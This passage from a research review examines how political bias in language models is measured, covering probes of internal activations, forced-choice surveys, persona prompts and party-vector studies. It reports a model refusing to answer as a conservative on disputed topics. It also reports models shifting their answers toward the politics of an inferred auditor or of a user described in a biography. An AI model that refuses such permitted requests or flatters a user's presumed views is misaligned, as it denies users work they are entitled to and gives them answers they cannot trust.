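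Refusals can also bias a score. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Tam probed, on questions with one liberal and one conservative answer. The model mostly gave liberal answers, and it often refused when told to answer as a conservative, especially on disputed social topics. Leaving out the refusals would base the model's score on the less contentious questions, and counting them as moderate answers would treat refusing as a political position.

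### Two explanations of the left lean

Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may result from forced-choice questions. A model that must agree or disagree that government should regulate companies more cannot give the balanced answer it would otherwise give, and its default choice may be the one the test counts as progressive. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fits this account, since it gives mostly liberal answers to two-choice questions and balanced ones to open prompts.

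A model's answers may also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* had six models describe the person most likely to be asking a survey question. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar professional, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. The models also predicted that this person would want a left-wing answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models' answers moved left when a biography identified the user as liberal and right when it said conservative.

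However, the lean appears even under conditions that should weaken it. All six models scored well to the left on the Political Compass, even though agreeing with everything would push them to the right, and the audit cites this as support for a genuine lean. The open-ended, unsteered essays that Kim and colleagues collected also sounded liberal. Their "I believe that" opening required the models to give an opinion, but the models did not have to choose from a list of answers.

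Comparing base and aligned models gives further evidence of a real tendency. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the voter survey to both versions of three models. The base versions mostly scored near the centre, and the aligned versions scored further left, near the average strong Democrat. On the 2022 questions, the shift was 3.4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 2.9 for Falcon 3 and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 70B, on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about 4.

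The base models' central position could partly be an artefact of a tendency to answer "support". A model that gave this answer to almost every proposal, liberal or conservative, would score near the middle. The researchers found that reversing the order of "support" and "oppose" rarely changed the answers, but a model that always answers "support" would pass that check. Reversing the meaning of each proposal would reveal this tendency.

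These findings conflict with Tam's less than they seem to. Tam's base model also took a mix of sides, attacking Medicare for All and defending abortion rights, which could average out near the centre on a survey. The studies differ mainly on the aligned model, which gives balanced answers when it is free to list arguments and liberal ones when it has to choose. Most plausibly, alignment training produces a real tendency to pick liberal answers when forced to choose, but users would see it less often than questionnaires suggest.

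The neutral point is as uncertain for a model's answers as it is for a probe. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models told to be centrists gave much the same answers as they did by default, although their item-by-item answers put them on the libertarian left. Researchers therefore need to say whether they are comparing a model with the average voter, the midpoint of a questionnaire or the model's own portrayal of a centrist.

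### Linking readings to answers

A sound way to test the probe is to measure how well its readings predict one model's answers to many prompts. For example, a researcher could write 20 prompts on each of 15 topics, varying the wording, the order of the options and which answer is liberal. If the prompts were independent, the 300 pairs of readings and answers would give a correlation with a standard error of about 0.06. Prompts on the same topic resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the analysis should resample whole topics. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues allowed for this, 38 of their 40 comparisons between opposing wordings remained significant.

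The researcher has to record the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Once the model has written "I oppose this policy", the probe can detect the answer from those words, so agreement between the probe and the answer would not show what led to the answer. For open-ended replies, scoring several answers to each prompt is more reliable than scoring one. The raters should not see the probe's reading or any persona in the prompt, and they should score the position an answer takes separately from its style.

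The analysis should then compare prompts within each topic. Suppose the probe's readings are left-wing for healthcare prompts and right-wing for policing prompts, and the model's answers follow the same pattern. If the two topics' averages are four within-topic standard deviations apart on both measures, the overall correlation is 0.80 even if the readings don't help predict individual answers within either topic. Subtracting each topic's average from both measures removes this effect.

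Giving a model personas, or short descriptions of invented people, can make its political answers vary more. Bernardelle and colleagues gave seven models 200,000 personas. The answers covered 14% to 35% of the Political Compass in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and up to 49% in those with 70 billion or more. This variation makes it easier to see whether the probe's readings and the model's answers change together.

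However, the test is too easy if the persona states its politics. In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's Chilean data, one model's choices showed whether a persona was on the left or right with 92.5% accuracy when the profile gave the person's position on the scale. Without that line, accuracy fell to between 52.2% and 55.9% across the three models tested, below the 57.3% from always guessing the larger group. The choices had only repeated what was in the prompt, and a probe could agree with a model's answers just because both reflect the persona's stated politics. To support a claim about the model's own leaning, the main test should use prompts with no persona, or with personas whose descriptions do not mention politics.

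Without personas, the probe's readings may vary too little for a fair test. Tam's readings had a standard deviation of only 0.07, and if nearly every reply is balanced, the answers hardly vary either. A correlation near zero would then be inconclusive. Paraphrasing each prompt shows how much of the variation in readings is repeatable. Forced-choice probabilities, such as a 60% chance of "support", can differ even when the chosen answers are the same.

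Comparing average readings across models gives far fewer data points. With three models, the two rankings agree perfectly by chance one time in six. With five, only a perfect match (ρ = 1 or −1) is significant at the 5% level, and with ten the correlation has to reach about 0.65. Related models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, provide even less evidence than unrelated ones. Each model also has its own probe with its own zero, so Mistral's 0.143 and Llama 2's 0.054 may differ for reasons unrelated to politics, and adding more models would not fix that.

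### Party vectors and election surveys

*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to link internal political signals to people's answers, and it uses personas as its units of analysis. It tests whether a model's activations predict voters' choices better than the model's stated answers do. The study covers seven models and six national elections, with 280,000 combinations of personas and more than 24 million configurations.

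They first fitted a probe for each party to statements, answers and comments from voting-advice websites. On held-out data, the probes had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) above 0.96, compared with about 0.33 for shuffled labels. The texts include parties' own comments, so vocabulary may explain much of this success.

The researchers then looked inside the MLP blocks. A block's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the text:

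MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Here x is the block's input, the v's are vectors in the trained model, and each m measures how strongly the text activates its vector. Ball and colleagues selected vectors that aligned unusually well with a party's probe, in either direction, and kept those for which reversing the contribution made the party's name less likely as the next word. They then amplified the chosen vectors on 1,280 persona prompts about unrelated matters, such as which ice cream the person would order. This raised the party names' scores significantly, whereas amplifying random vectors to the same degree had no significant effect.

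Each persona combined attributes such as age, education, income and views on immigration, in one of ten wordings, and ended by asking which party the person would vote for. The activations of the party vectors gave one estimate of how support varied between groups, and the probabilities of the party names as the next word gave another. Ball and colleagues compared both with national election surveys and counted a win for the internal estimate when

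distance of answers from survey − distance of activations from survey > 0

The internal estimates were often more accurate than the model's own answers, but the gains varied by country and attribute. They were most consistent for age, education and employment in the United States and the United Kingdom. For political orientation, they were large in the United Kingdom and much smaller in the Netherlands. For most parties, the internal method also did better than giving the model the same party positions in its prompt, so access to that information does not explain the gains.

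Some of the reported improvements would be hard for a forecaster to achieve. One analysis highlights the cases in which the internal estimate was more accurate than the model's answers, but a forecaster could not identify those cases without already having the survey. Ball and colleagues propose using the internal estimate when the model's probabilities are spread over many categories. That rule needs testing on an election that wasn't used to choose it.

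Aligned models showed larger gains than base models in most countries, which suggests that alignment training moves the answers away from the survey results more than it moves the internal signals. This fits Tam's finding that an aligned model retains partisan information even though its text is balanced. But the personas describe voters, and Ball and colleagues say that their results do not show that models hold political preferences.

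The study also measures how close the probe's estimates and those from the model's answers each are to the survey, but not how well they agree with each other. Both could be equally far from the survey in opposite directions. The existing data already include an internal score and answer probabilities for every persona. Correlating these among personas with the same stated orientation and views would show how much the party vectors add to the information in the prompt when predicting the model's answers.
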